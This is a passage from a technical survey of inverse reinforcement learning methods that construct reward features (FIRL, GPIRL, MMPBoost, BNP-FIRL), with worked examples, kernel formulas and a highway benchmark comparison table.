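The squared variation is 0.75² + 3 · 0.25² = 0.75. Splitting on "pad" reduces it to 0.5, and so does splitting on "dry". Splitting on "red floor" only reduces it to 0.67. Suppose the procedure breaks the tie in favour of "pad". The two leaves then have average rewards of 0.25 and −0.25. Both pads get the same reward, which cannot explain why the expert moves off the wet one. The pad leaf needs another split, and "dry" separates its two tiles. The other leaf can stay whole because its two tiles already have the same reward.

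The result is three composite features: "pad and dry" with a reward of 0.75, "pad and not dry" with −0.25, and "not pad" with −0.25. None of them uses "red floor". A second optimisation step would return the same rewards with an objective of zero. A person would have described the reward with one conjunction instead of three, but a tree must assign every tile to a leaf and cannot merge leaves from different branches.

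If the floor is red only under the dry pad, a single test for "red floor" removes all the variation, and the tree stops with two leaves. The correct description needs two tests. In the earlier case of one pad on one red tile, sparsity left the right and wrong features tied, but here the preference for a small tree favours the wrong feature, because a distractor that happens to coincide with a conjunction is simpler than the conjunction. An L1 penalty would lead to the same error, since it is twice as large for weights of 1 on both "pad" and "dry" as for a weight of 1 on "red floor".

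### Where the sparsity comes from

FIRL's sparsity comes from the size of the tree rather than a penalty on weights, so there is no λ to tune. A tree with L leaves contains L − 1 tests, so the reward can depend on at most L − 1 atomic features, however many the designer supplied. The search also takes little computation, because with thirty atomic features each node compares only thirty possible tests rather than every conjunction of them.

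That efficiency depends on building the tree one test at a time, and such a search can miss a combination of features that are useless separately. Suppose the expert likes tiles that are dry or have a pad, but not both, and all four kinds of tile are equally common. Half of the pad tiles are good and so are half of the others, so "pad" explains nothing by itself, and neither does "dry". The search would choose any distractor with a slight chance correlation with the reward before either of them. The highway's police rule is easier to find. If only the penalty for speeding near police matters, fast driving has a lower average reward than slow driving, so the tree can test for "fast" first and then for "near police" among the fast cases.

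The tree also puts each state in exactly one leaf, so composite features cannot overlap. This suits a rule with exceptions but not a sum of separate preferences. If the expert likes pads, dislikes water and dislikes darkness, each by a fixed amount, a linear reward needs three weights. A tree may need a leaf for each of the eight combinations, and with ten such preferences it may need 1,024. Each leaf also has its own reward, so learning the reward for pads in dry, bright places does not help with pads in dark ones. Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attributed most of FIRL's shortfall against their own method to this restriction. On one task, their method needed 4 composite features, while FIRL produced 21.

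A reward from FIRL can therefore depend on few atomic features and still be long. *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* criticizes FIRL for a limited ability to represent nonlinear combinations of features. This is best read as a criticism of that length, because a tree with enough leaves can represent any function of yes-or-no features. FIRL needs its features in that form, so a designer has to convert a distance into a series of thresholds. A reward that changes smoothly with distance then takes many leaves to approximate.

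### The highway experiment

Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with two expert drivers, both of whom like to go fast. The "lawful" driver avoids speeding in the right lane, and the "outlaw" avoids speeding near police cars. Each rule combines speed with a second condition. The algorithms also received many distractor features.

One of the rival methods was Abbeel and Ng's. Another was maximum margin planning (MMP), which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006. MMP looks for weights under which the expert outperforms every other policy by a margin, and the margin is wider for policies that differ more from the expert's:

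w·μ(expert) ≥ w·μ(π) + loss(π) for every policy π

Here loss(π) measures how much π differs from the demonstrations. MMP allows violations but penalises them, and it keeps the weights small by penalising their squares. This squared penalty does not favour sparsity. If two features always coincide, the weights (½, ½) and (1, 0) give the same reward, but their sums of squares are ½ and 1, so MMP uses both features.

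Levine and colleagues later published a longer comparison that included MMPBoost, a version of MMP that constructs features. They scored each policy by the share of the expert's actions it mispredicts, by the distance between its feature expectations and the expert's, and by its average speed:

| Method | Lawful: mispredicted | Lawful: distance | Lawful: speed | Outlaw: mispredicted | Outlaw: distance | Outlaw: speed |
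|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost (S) | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost (L) | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
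| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

FIRL comes first on both accuracy measures for both drivers, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the measure. For the lawful driver, FIRL makes 46 per cent fewer mispredictions than the random policy, and MMP makes 37 per cent fewer. Measured by distance between feature expectations, FIRL closes 89 per cent of the random policy's gap, and MMP closes only half.

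The speeds suggest that the distances are a better guide than the error counts. MMP drives a short way, slows to speed 1 and stays there, although the expert averages 2.4. It still predicts 73 per cent of the expert's actions correctly, because changing lanes a moment late counts as much as giving up on speed altogether. FIRL mispredicts nearly a quarter of the actions but still drives very much like the expert, so most of its errors are probably harmless.

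A small distance is also limited evidence, and how limited depends on which features it covers. Suppose an expert drives fast half the time and is near police half the time, but never both at once. An imitator that is also near police half the time, and drives fast whenever it is near police and only then, has the same totals for "fast" and "near police" but speeds past police every time. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee does not rule this out, because it covers only rewards that are linear in the matched features. Unlike expected value difference, none of the three scores measures how much true reward a policy loses.

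### Why boosting did not remove the distractors

MMPBoost is the most informative comparison, because it also builds new features with decision trees. It fits a reward that is linear in the supplied features. It then finds the best path under that reward, with the margin term included, and trains a classifier to distinguish the states on this path from those on the expert's path. The classifier becomes a new feature, and the process repeats. Levine and colleagues tried various settings and reported representative results with trees of depth 5 and eight rounds of boosting.

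The extra features made almost no difference. MMPBoost did slightly worse than plain MMP for the lawful driver and slightly better for the outlaw, and it slowed to speed 1 just as MMP did. Boosting only adds features, so the distractors in the original linear reward remain. If they have already led the learner to a poor policy, the next classifier learns to distinguish that policy from the expert's, and the differences it finds may have little to do with what the expert wanted.

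Levine and colleagues therefore gave MMPBoost a crude form of selection. They started it with one feature, let the others enter only through the classifiers, and ran sixteen rounds to make up for the smaller start. The (S) variant started with the indicator for speed 1, which they knew to be relevant and expected to help most. The (L) variant started with the indicator for the middle lane. Starting with the speed indicator fixed the most visible fault, as MMPBoost (S) matched the lawful driver's average speed to three decimal places. Its misprediction rate for that driver was only 1.2 percentage points higher than FIRL's, though the comparison has no error bars.

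But the videos showed that MMPBoost (S) had not learned either rule. The lawful version sometimes sped in the right lane, and the outlaw version often sped near police cars. MMPBoost (L) broke the same rules, and its lawful version eventually slowed to speed 1 and stayed there. Judged by average speed alone, MMPBoost (S) would have ranked above FIRL for the lawful driver, so a learner can match an expert's overall speed without learning when the expert drives fast.

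Levine and colleagues suggest that MMPBoost's classifiers use only two paths, the expert's and the current best one, while FIRL's optimisation step covers the entire state space. Two paths contain few states, and many distractors will separate them by chance. If the expert happened to pass more motorcycles, "motorcycle ahead" is enough to tell the paths apart. But a reward that penalised the absence of motorcycles would affect thousands of other states, and FIRL has to fit one tree to the rewards of all of them. MMPBoost's fixed tree depth probably made matters worse. A tree of depth 5 has room for 31 tests even if it needs fewer, while FIRL can stop growing its tree as soon as the tree explains the expert's behaviour. Levine and colleagues offered their account as an intuition and left a proper theoretical comparison to future work. They did not test FIRL with a tree of fixed depth, which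 would have been the obvious control.

### An expert who makes mistakes

FIRL's constraints require every demonstrated action to be optimal. Suppose the person steering the robot on the six tiles starts at the top left and, through inattention, goes down, along the bottom row and up to the pad, instead of straight along the top. The detour yields a return of 6.56, compared with 8.1 for the direct route. If FIRL makes the detour optimal by changing only the reward of the top-middle tile, it needs a penalty of at least 1.71 there, which is more than the pad's reward per step.

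The tree then has to separate that tile from the others, using whatever atomic features distinguish it. If it is the only tile next to a window, the reward gains a leaf for "not pad and next to a window", with a large penalty. In the next building, the robot will avoid windows. The MaxEnt model, by contrast, can treat the detour as an unlikely choice and leave the reward unchanged.

An expert who does different things in the same state causes another problem, because the constraints then require both actions to be equally good. Allowing some violations, as MMP does, would make the constraints less brittle, but it would also add a penalty weight to tune, and not needing one is an advantage of FIRL. More demonstrations do not solve the problem either, since they bring more mistakes for the tree to fit. When Levine and colleagues ran FIRL on noisy demonstrations in 2011, it learned an overly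 complex reward that made the expert's mistakes optimal.

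## 2011: Gaussian-process rewards with learned relevance weights

In 2011, Levine and colleagues introduced Gaussian process inverse reinforcement learning (GPIRL) to combine the advantages of FIRL and the MaxEnt methods. FIRL can represent a rule such as "don't speed near police", but it treats every mistake the expert makes as intentional. The MaxEnt methods allow for mistakes, but their reward can only be a weighted sum of features. GPIRL keeps the MaxEnt model of the expert and lets the reward be a nonlinear function of the features. It learns a relevance weight for each feature from the demonstrations, and a feature whose weight is close to zero has almost no influence on the reward.

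### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Pick any finite set of inputs, and the function's values there have a joint normal distribution, usually with mean zero. Their covariances come from a kernel, a formula that compares two inputs. GPIRL uses a common one, the squared exponential, which for a single feature x is

k(x, x′) = β exp( −½ Λ (x − x′)² )

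Here β is the variance of the function's values, and the weight Λ determines how quickly the correlation between two values falls as their inputs move apart.

Suppose a robot's reward depends on its distance from a charging pad in metres, with β = 1 and Λ = 4. The rewards at 0 and 0.1 metres then have a correlation of 0.98, and those at 0 and 1 metre only 0.135. The function is smooth over short distances and free to change over longer ones. If the rewards u at a few inputs are known, the average prediction at another input x is

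r(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ u

where K holds the covariances among the known inputs and k(x) those between x and each of them. With a reward of 1 at the pad and 0 a metre away, the prediction for half a metre is 0.53. At three metres it is practically zero, because the known rewards are too far away to be informative and the prediction falls back to the mean.

### One weight per feature

With several features, each one gets its own weight:

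k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = β exp( −½ Σₖ Λₖₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)² )

This is the automatic relevance determination (ARD) kernel. Cai (2026), in *Sparsity by Default*, traces the idea to David MacKay's work on neural networks, which won an energy-prediction contest in 1993. If two states are one unit apart in one feature and equal in all the others, a weight of 0 on that feature gives their rewards a correlation of 1, so the feature makes no difference. The correlation falls to 0.61 with a weight of 1 and to 0.135 with a weight of 4. Many papers use the length-scale ℓ = 1/√Λ instead of the weight Λ, so a weight of 4 corresponds to a length-scale of 0.5.

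The kernel requires similar rewards only for states that are close in every feature with a high weight. A fast car near police can therefore have a low reward even if fast cars elsewhere and slow cars near police do not. A linear learner would need a separate weight for that combination, while the kernel needs only the weights for speed and distance from police.

The weights come from the probability of the rewards under the GP. For n states with rewards u,

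log P(u | θ) = −½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K| − (n/2) log 2π

where θ stands for β and all the weights. The first term penalises rewards that differ between states the kernel treats as similar. The second penalises flexible kernels, under which many different reward functions are plausible. Consider two states one unit apart in a single feature, with β = 1. Leaving out the constant, the log density is:

| Rewards of the two states | Weight 0.02 | Weight 4 |
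|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.46 | −0.87 |
| 1 and 0 | −23.29 | −0.50 |

Equal rewards are about ten times as probable under the low weight as under the high one, but differing rewards are billions of times as probable under the high weight. A feature's weight therefore stays low unless explaining differences in the rewards requires a higher one.

### Learning rewards that nobody observes

In ordinary GP regression, u is data. In inverse reinforcement learning nobody observes the rewards, so Levine and colleagues treat u as unknown and learn it together with θ. To save computation they learn it only at a set of inducing points, which are chosen positions in feature space, and let the GP fill in the reward everywhere else. The quantity to maximise is

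P(u, θ | D) ∝ [ ∫ P(D | r) P(r | u, θ) dr ] · P(u, θ)

The integral averages over all the rewards r that are compatible with u. It has no closed form, because computing P(D | r) means solving a whole MDP. Levine and colleagues therefore assume that the reward between inducing points has no variance and always equals its average prediction:

r = Kᵣᵤᵀ Kᵤᵤ⁻¹ u

Kᵤᵤ holds the covariances among the inducing points, and Kᵣᵤ those between the inducing points and all states. The integral disappears, and the objective becomes

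log P(D | r = KᵣᵤᵀKᵤᵤ⁻¹u) + log P(u | θ) + log P(θ)

This is the MaxEnt log likelihood plus the GP's log density and a prior on the kernel. Their justification for the approximation is that a reward predicted for a new environment would take the same average form anyway. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Take the feature values of every state in the demonstrations as inducing points, and add random states up to the desired number.
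2. Build the kernel matrices from the current θ and compute r from the current u.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equations for r, which gives the log likelihood and its slope with respect to each state's reward.
4. Use the chain rule to turn these into slopes for u and θ, and add the slopes of the other two terms.
5. Take a step with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, and return to step 2 until the objective stops improving.

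With d features and n inducing points, building Kᵤᵤ takes time proportional to dn² and inverting it takes time proportional to n³, on every pass. For a grid of 1,024 states, n³ is about a billion if every state is an inducing point and a million if only 100 are. The size of Kᵣᵤ grows only linearly with the number of states. Inducing points do not speed up step 3, because it still covers the whole MDP. In principle a simple reward needs few inducing points, and two well-placed ones are enough for a reward with two constant regions.

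For a new environment, the learner puts the features of the new states into the same formula for r. States unlike any inducing point get a reward near zero. This is harmless if zero is near the middle of the learned rewards, but if most of them are negative, a planner will favor the states about which the demonstrations were least informative.

### Preventing a degenerate kernel

Learning u causes a problem that ordinary regression does not have. In the example of two equal rewards, the log density rises from −0.87 to 1.46 as the weight falls from 4 to 0.02, and it goes to infinity as the weight goes to zero. A zero weight forces the two states to have the same reward, so K has no inverse and −½ log|K| is infinite. In regression, noise in the data prevents this. Cai explains that the usual balance between fit and complexity comes from averaging over all possible functions. GPIRL instead picks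 a single u, which can always shrink towards zero to keep the other terms finite as K approaches a matrix with no inverse.

Levine and colleagues add two safeguards. They assume the positions of the inducing points are slightly noisy, which multiplies the covariance of any two different points by exp(−σ² Σₖ Λₖₖ), with 2σ² fixed at 0.01. If the weights sum to 4, two points that agree in every relevant feature then have a correlation of 0.98 instead of 1. This is not enough when all the weights go to zero together, or when β does, so they also include the term −½ tr(K⁻²) in the prior. This term penalises the squares of the entries of K⁻¹, which become huge when one point's reward almost determines another's.

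The second safeguard can work against sparsity. Suppose two inducing points differ by one unit in a distractor and agree in everything else, and the relevant features have a total weight of 4. The penalty is about 1/β² if the distractor also has a weight of 4, but about 1,275/β² if its weight is zero, because the points are then near-duplicates. The optimiser can compensate by raising β, but this makes the GP term somewhat worse.

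### The sparsity penalty

To push weights towards zero, Levine and colleagues subtract a penalty from the objective:

φ(Λ) = Σᵢ log(Λᵢᵢ + 1)

They tried several penalties and got the best results with this one. Its slope at a weight Λ is 1/(Λ + 1), while an L1 penalty with λ = 1 has a slope of 1 everywhere:

| Weight | L1 penalty | log(Λ + 1) | Pull of L1 | Pull of the log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
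| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.61 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 99 | 4.61 | 1 | 0.01 |

The L1 and log penalties shrink a weight just above zero equally strongly, but the log penalty barely affects a large weight. It therefore shrinks the weights of relevant features much less than L1 does.

In *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization*, Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2007) studied the penalty log(1 + |t|/ε), which is GPIRL's penalty when ε = 1. In one of their examples, plain L1 minimization failed to recover a 512-entry signal with 130 nonzero entries from 256 measurements. Solving L1 problems repeatedly, with weights that approximate the log penalty, recovered it exactly after two rounds. The example is a linear problem with known measurements, so it shows what the penalty can do in good conditions, but not how well it selects reward features.

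The log penalty also treats redundant features differently from L1. In the earlier example, the robot's charging pad stands on the only red tile, so the features "pad" and "red floor" always change together and the kernel depends only on the sum of their weights. The weights (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) therefore fit equally well, and the L1 penalty is 4 for each pair. The log penalty is 1.61 for the first two pairs and 2.20 for (2, 2), so it favours using a single feature, but it doesn't favour the right feature over the other. Both single-feature solutions are local optima, and the starting point determines which one the optimiser finds. If the weights start out equal, their slopes are equal too, and the optimiser may never separate them.

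Candès and colleagues recommend an ε slightly smaller than the expected size of the nonzero entries. A very small ε makes the penalty closer to a count of the nonzero weights, but it makes bad local optima more likely. In GPIRL, ε is 1 whatever units the features have. If the designer measures distance in centimetres instead of metres, a weight of 4 has to become 0.0004 to give the same rewards. The penalty on it then falls from 1.61 to 0.0004, so the feature is almost unpenalized.

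### Warped features and local optima

The squared exponential suits rewards that change smoothly, but many rules have thresholds. Suppose the reward changes abruptly when an object is three cells away and is constant beyond that. A weight of 4 lets the rewards at 2.5 and 3.5 cells differ, but it also makes those at 10 and 20 cells nearly independent, so the learner needs separate evidence about each distance.

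For continuous features, Levine and colleagues therefore pass each one through an S-shaped function before comparing states:

w(x) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(x − m)/ℓ ) )

Here ℓ is the width of the S-curve, not a length-scale. With the centre m at 3 and ℓ at 0.1, distances of 2.5 and 3.5 become 0.007 and 0.993, while 10 and 20 both become 1. The algorithm learns each feature's m and ℓ together with the other parameters. The reward can still vary in any smooth way around the threshold, so this approach is more general than fitting an S-curve to the reward itself.

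Warping makes the optimisation harder. If ℓ becomes small while the centre is still in the wrong place, moving the centre slightly changes the warped value of hardly any state. The objective's slope with respect to the centre is then almost zero, so the search leaves the centre where it is. GPIRL's objective can have several local optima even with the plain kernel, but it was with the warped kernel that Levine and colleagues needed random restarts to find a good solution consistently.

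### Objectworld

Levine and colleagues designed a benchmark, objectworld, that combines an interaction with many distractors. It is a 32-by-32 grid containing randomly placed objects, each of which has an inner and an outer colour. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and each action has a 30 per cent chance of moving it in a different random direction. The true reward depends on two outer colours:

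- positive within 3 cells of outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of outer colour 2
- negative within 3 cells of outer colour 1 otherwise
- zero everywhere else

Inner colours and all other outer colours are distractors. With C possible colours, the continuous version has 2C features, each giving the distance to the nearest object with a particular inner or outer colour. The discrete version replaces each distance with 32 yes-or-no features, each indicating whether the object is closer than a given number of cells. This gives 128 features for two colours and 768 for twelve, although two well-chosen thresholds are enough to express the rule.

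The demonstrations were 8-step paths sampled from the MaxEnt model. One test varied the number of paths from 4 to 128, and another used 32 paths and varied the number of colours from 2 to 12. Each learned reward was scored by EVD on the training grid and on four new grids with the objects in different places, over 8 repetitions.

With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true one. Sixteen demonstrations contain only 128 decisions, on a grid with 1,024 states. GPIRL's scores stayed high as the number of colours rose to twelve, when 22 of the 24 distances were distractors. FIRL and MaxEnt improved with more demonstrations but scored below GPIRL throughout.

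One baseline was MaxEnt with a Laplace prior, the feature-sparse linear method. It did better than plain MaxEnt, so the preference for few features helped, but it could not represent the rule. Suppose the true rewards are 1 near both colours, −1 near colour 1 only and 0 near neither. Any reward that adds separate contributions from the two colours and matches these three values must give 2 to places near colour 2 only, where the true reward is 0. The agent would prefer those places to the ones near both colours, which the expert was looking for. With continuous features MaxEnt did even worse, because a linear function of distance cannot express a threshold.

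Objectworld favours GPIRL in several ways. The main one, which Levine and colleagues acknowledge, is that they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods. They expect MaxEnt to do about as well as GPIRL when good linear features are available. They also sampled the demonstrations from the MaxEnt model, so GPIRL had the correct model of the expert's mistakes and FIRL did not.

The comparison also does not show how much the relevance weights contributed. FIRL and MaxEnt with a Laplace prior can also drop distractors, so GPIRL's lead may come entirely from combining a model of mistakes with nonlinear rewards. A version of GPIRL with one shared weight for all features would have isolated the effect of ARD, but the paper does not include one.

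### The highway and human drivers

On the simulated highway, the agent can change lanes and drive at up to four times the speed of traffic. The features are its speed, its lane, and the distances to the nearest car, motorcycle, civilian vehicle and police vehicle, ahead and behind, in each lane. The demonstrations were 2 to 64 paths of 32 steps each. On the police rule described earlier, GPIRL's lead with discrete features was modest on the training highway and large on new ones. With continuous features, the linear methods had difficulty even on the training highway. A second rule, against speeding in the right lane, gave similar results.

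The contrast between training and transfer results is the paper's best evidence that GPIRL found the right features, because most of the coincidences that let other distances substitute for "near police" disappear in new traffic.

Levine and colleagues also collected between 2 and 16 demonstrations from people driving in the simulator. GPIRL again learned the rule more accurately than the other methods. Its scores were similar to those with synthetic demonstrations, which suggests that the MaxEnt model describes people's errors in this task reasonably well. Because the people were following a rule that the researchers had written, the experiment tests whether GPIRL can cope with clumsy driving, but not whether it can discover drivers' unknown preferences.

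### Do the weights measure relevance?

The GPIRL paper reports EVD scores and pictures of the learned rewards, but no learned weights. The claim that GPIRL determines the relevance of each feature naturally suggests that ranking features by weight would put the ones the expert cared about first. Research on Gaussian processes in ordinary regression, where the same kernel is standard, gives several reasons to be careful with such a ranking.

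The simplest problem is that weights depend on units, as the example of metres and centimetres showed. Cai recommends rescaling every input to the same variance before fitting. Objectworld's distances are all in cells, so they are comparable, but the highway features mix distances with speeds and lanes. The warped kernel removes part of the problem, since every warped feature lies between 0 and 1, but a feature that uses only the middle of its S-curve then needs a larger weight to have the same effect.

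Weights also depend on the shape of an input's effect. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes*, built a test with eight inputs that matter equally. The output was the sum of eight sine curves, one for each input and all with the same variance, plus noise. Over the range of the data, the slowest curve was almost a straight line and the fastest went through a full cycle. They fitted a GP to 300 points, repeated this 200 times, and used the inverse length-scale, √Λ, to measure relevance. By this measure, the inputs with nearly straight curves were far less relevant than those with strongly bent curves. When they removed one input at a time and measured how much the predictions changed, all eight were about equally important.

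A high weight means the reward function changes quickly along a feature, not that it changes a lot overall. An expert's reward may depend strongly and linearly on speed, and only slightly on a sharp rule about lane position, yet lane position could still get the higher weight. GPIRL's Λ is the square of the measure Piironen and Vehtari used, so it exaggerates the difference further.

Low weights rarely reach zero either. Cai fitted a GP to 120 observations of a function that ignores its second input. The length-scales were about 1.7 and 140, equivalent to weights of about 0.35 and 0.00005. The input to discard is obvious here, but harder cases require choosing a cutoff. With three relevant inputs and 150 observations, the weakest relevant input was almost indistinguishable from the irrelevant ones once there were 40 inputs in total. GPIRL's log penalty can in principle produce exact zeros,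 but not if the optimiser works with the logarithms of the weights, which is the usual way to keep them positive.

One remedy Cai describes, which would be easy to use in IRL, is to add a feature with random values and keep only the real features whose weights are clearly higher than its weight. Even then, there is no general theorem that ARD finds the right inputs as the data grow, though such theorems exist for GP models that explicitly switch inputs on and off. The data also often determine the ratio between a length-scale and the overall variance much better than the length-scale itself, so two fits with nearly the same predictions can have visibly different weights.

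Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017), in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis of the posterior predictive distribution*, proposed measuring relevance from the predictions instead. One of their methods changes one input slightly at each data point and measures how much the predicted distribution changes. The other measures how much the average prediction varies as one input moves over its plausible range. On the same kind of test with normally distributed inputs, both methods gave the eight inputs almost equal relevance. With evenly spread inputs, both still favoured the inputs with strongly curved effects, but less than ARD did.

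Neither method fits IRL exactly, because a large change in the reward may have no effect on what the agent does. A closer fit would be to hold one feature constant in the learned reward, solve the MDP again, and see how much value the new policy loses under the original learned reward. This doesn't require the true reward, so it would work in real applications. It would show which features the learned policy depends on, though these may not be the ones the expert cared about.

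These problems do not make the kernel worse at prediction. Piironen and Vehtari stress that separate length-scales often improve the fit, and GPIRL's transfer scores do not depend on anyone reading the weights. But the first reason for wanting few features was that a person could read the result, and GPIRL helps with that less than it seems to. Unlike a linear weight, a relevance weight does not show whether the expert likes or dislikes a feature. It also does not show how the feature combines with others, so a person has to plot the reward to learn either.

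### Keeping the uncertainty about the reward

GPIRL returns a single reward, although a GP can quantify how uncertain each prediction is. Levine and colleagues suggested using that uncertainty to build a policy that avoids states whose reward is uncertain, or to request further demonstrations in those states. GPIRL discards much of this information by assuming zero variance between inducing points, and the rest by choosing a single u.

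Dilkas (2019), in *Variational Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, restored it by learning a normal distribution q(u) with mean μ and covariance Σ instead of a single u. Between the inducing points, the reward keeps the variance that the GP assigns to it. Write the MaxEnt log likelihood as tᵀr − v(r), where t counts the visits to each state in the demonstrations and v(r) collects the terms that involve state values. The objective is then

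L = tᵀKᵣᵤᵀKᵤᵤ⁻¹μ − E[ v(r) ] − KL( q(u) ‖ p(u) )

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q(u) is from the GP prior and is never negative. L is a lower bound on the log probability of the demonstrations, and it gets tighter as q gets closer to the true posterior.

This also removes the cause of the degenerate kernels. The log probability of a set of discrete actions cannot exceed zero, so L cannot go to infinity however small the weights become.

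The average of v(r) has no closed-form formula, because evaluating v(r) for each reward requires solving an MDP. Dilkas proved that the derivative of the average equals the average of the derivatives wherever the derivative exists, so the gradient can be estimated from sampled rewards. The experiments were very small, and one had only three states and two single-step demonstrations. The learned covariances differed between clear and noisy demonstrations but did not reflect the number of demonstrations, which is a serious gap for anyone deciding whether to collect more. The method also still learns a single value for each relevance weight, so it represents uncertainty about a state's reward but not about which features matter.

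Later work has made it practical to estimate this kind of uncertainty in larger problems. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) learn a distribution over the values of actions and derive the rewards from it in one step, which avoids re-solving an MDP for every candidate reward. They applied the method to simulated driving and to two Atari games, learning from raw pixels. The kernel of their learned distribution compares states through a neural network's internal representation, so it has no weights on named features for a person to inspect.

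## 2013: A Bayesian prior over logical features

In 2013, Choi and Kim designed BNP-FIRL (Bayesian nonparametric FIRL) to tolerate an expert's mistakes, as GPIRL does, and return readable rules, as FIRL does. But people have to plot GPIRL's reward to understand it, and FIRL treats every mistake as intentional. As in FIRL, the designer supplies yes-or-no atomic features, and the composite features are logical conjunctions of them. BNP-FIRL starts with a probability distribution over all possible sets of conjunctions and uses the demonstrations to update it, whereas FIRL grows a single tree.

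The reward is a weighted sum of K conjunctions:

r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_K φ_K(s)

Unlike the leaves of FIRL's tree, these conjunctions can overlap, so separate preferences add up. But K and the conjunctions are not known in advance. Each atomic feature can appear in a conjunction, appear negated, or be absent, so M atomic features allow 3^M conjunctions, or about 387 million for 18 features.

"Nonparametric" means that the model does not fix the number of parameters beforehand. The word can also refer to other unknowns. For example, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) did not fix the number of reward functions behind a set of demonstrations.

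### The Indian buffet process

A binary matrix can record which conjunction uses which atomic feature. Here is one for four atomic features from the highway task:

| Atomic feature | Conjunction 1 | Conjunction 2 | Conjunction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Near police | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Motorcycle ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column is "fast and near police", the second is "fast and in the right lane", and the third is just "right lane".

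The Indian buffet process is a probability distribution over matrices like this one, with no limit on the number of columns. Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich (2006), in *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models*, explain it with customers who walk one by one along a buffet of infinitely many dishes. In BNP-FIRL the customers are atomic features and the dishes are conjunctions. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean α. Customer i then takes each dish that earlier customers have tried with probability

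(number of earlier customers who took it) / i

and adds a Poisson number of new dishes with mean α/i.

In the matrix above, "fast" arrives first and takes two dishes. "Near police" has a 1/2 chance of taking each dish and takes only the first. "Right lane" has a 2/3 chance of taking the first dish and a 1/3 chance of taking the second. It takes only the second, plus a new dish. "Motorcycle ahead" takes nothing, which has a probability of ½ · ½ · ¾ · e^(−1/4), or about 15 per cent, when α = 1. Customers are more likely to take popular dishes, but the order in which they arrive does not affect the distribution if one ignores the order of the columns.

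Each row contains α ones on average, and the expected number of columns in use is α(1 + ½ + … + 1/M). With M = 128 atomic features and α = 1, this gives about 5.4 conjunctions and 128 ones, or roughly 24 atomic features per conjunction. Changing α does not shorten the conjunctions, because it scales both numbers equally. A conjunction of 24 conditions is unreadable and almost never true, so the buffet process alone is a poor prior for short rules.

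Ghahramani and colleagues describe a version with a second parameter that makes customers less likely to share dishes. The second parameter would shorten the conjunctions, but every atomic feature would still belong to α of them on average, whether or not the expert cared about it.

### The three parts of the prior

Choi and Kim used a different solution, from a model of gene activity. Rai and Daumé (2009), in *The Infinite Hierarchical Factor Regression Model*, wanted to allow for genes that play no part in any biological pathway, and let some customers leave the restaurant before taking a dish. BNP-FIRL does the same with atomic features. Its prior has three parts:

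- x has one entry per atomic feature, which is 1 if any conjunction may use that feature.
- Z is the buffet matrix, which assigns atomic features to conjunctions.
- U has an entry for each position in Z and determines whether the atomic feature appears as it is or negated.

Conjunction k is therefore the logical "and" of every atomic feature m for which xₘ = 1 and Zₘₖ = 1, with features negated where U indicates negation. Each xₘ is 1 with probability κ, which has a beta distribution with parameters β₁ and β₂. When β₂ is much larger than β₁, most entries of x are zero. A fair coin flip determines each entry of U.

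The parameter α thus controls the number of conjunctions, and β₁ and β₂ control how many different atomic features they use between them. When x removes an atomic feature, the remaining rows of Z follow the same buffet process as if that feature had never been included. If x leaves only three of the 128 atomic features and α is 1, the expected number of conjunctions under the prior is 1.8, with an average of 1.6 atomic features each, instead of 5.4 conjunctions with 24.

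U is less trivial than it looks. On a highway with four speeds, the conjunction "not speed 1 and not speed 2" covers the same cases as "speed 3 or speed 4", which is not a conjunction.

To connect rewards with behaviour, Choi and Kim adopted Ramachandran and Amir's model of the expert:

P(a | s) ∝ exp( η Q\*(s, a) )

Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and η expresses confidence in the expert. This closely resembles the MaxEnt model, except that the MaxEnt expert also expects to make mistakes later. The posterior probability of a reward is then proportional to

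P(D | r) · P(w) · P(x) · P(Z) · P(U)

### The sampler

No formula gives this posterior, so BNP-FIRL uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each candidate reward in proportion to its posterior probability. One sweep of the walk has five steps:

1. For each atomic feature m, compute the likelihood of the demonstrations with xₘ = 1 and with xₘ = 0. Multiply the first by β₁ + n and the second by β₂ + M − n, where n is the number of other atomic features in use, and draw xₘ with those odds.
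2. Draw each entry of U in proportion to the likelihoods of its two values.
3. Draw each entry of Z in the same way, after multiplying the likelihood for 1 by c and the likelihood for 0 by M − c, where c is the number of other atomic features in that column. Skip entries for which c is zero.
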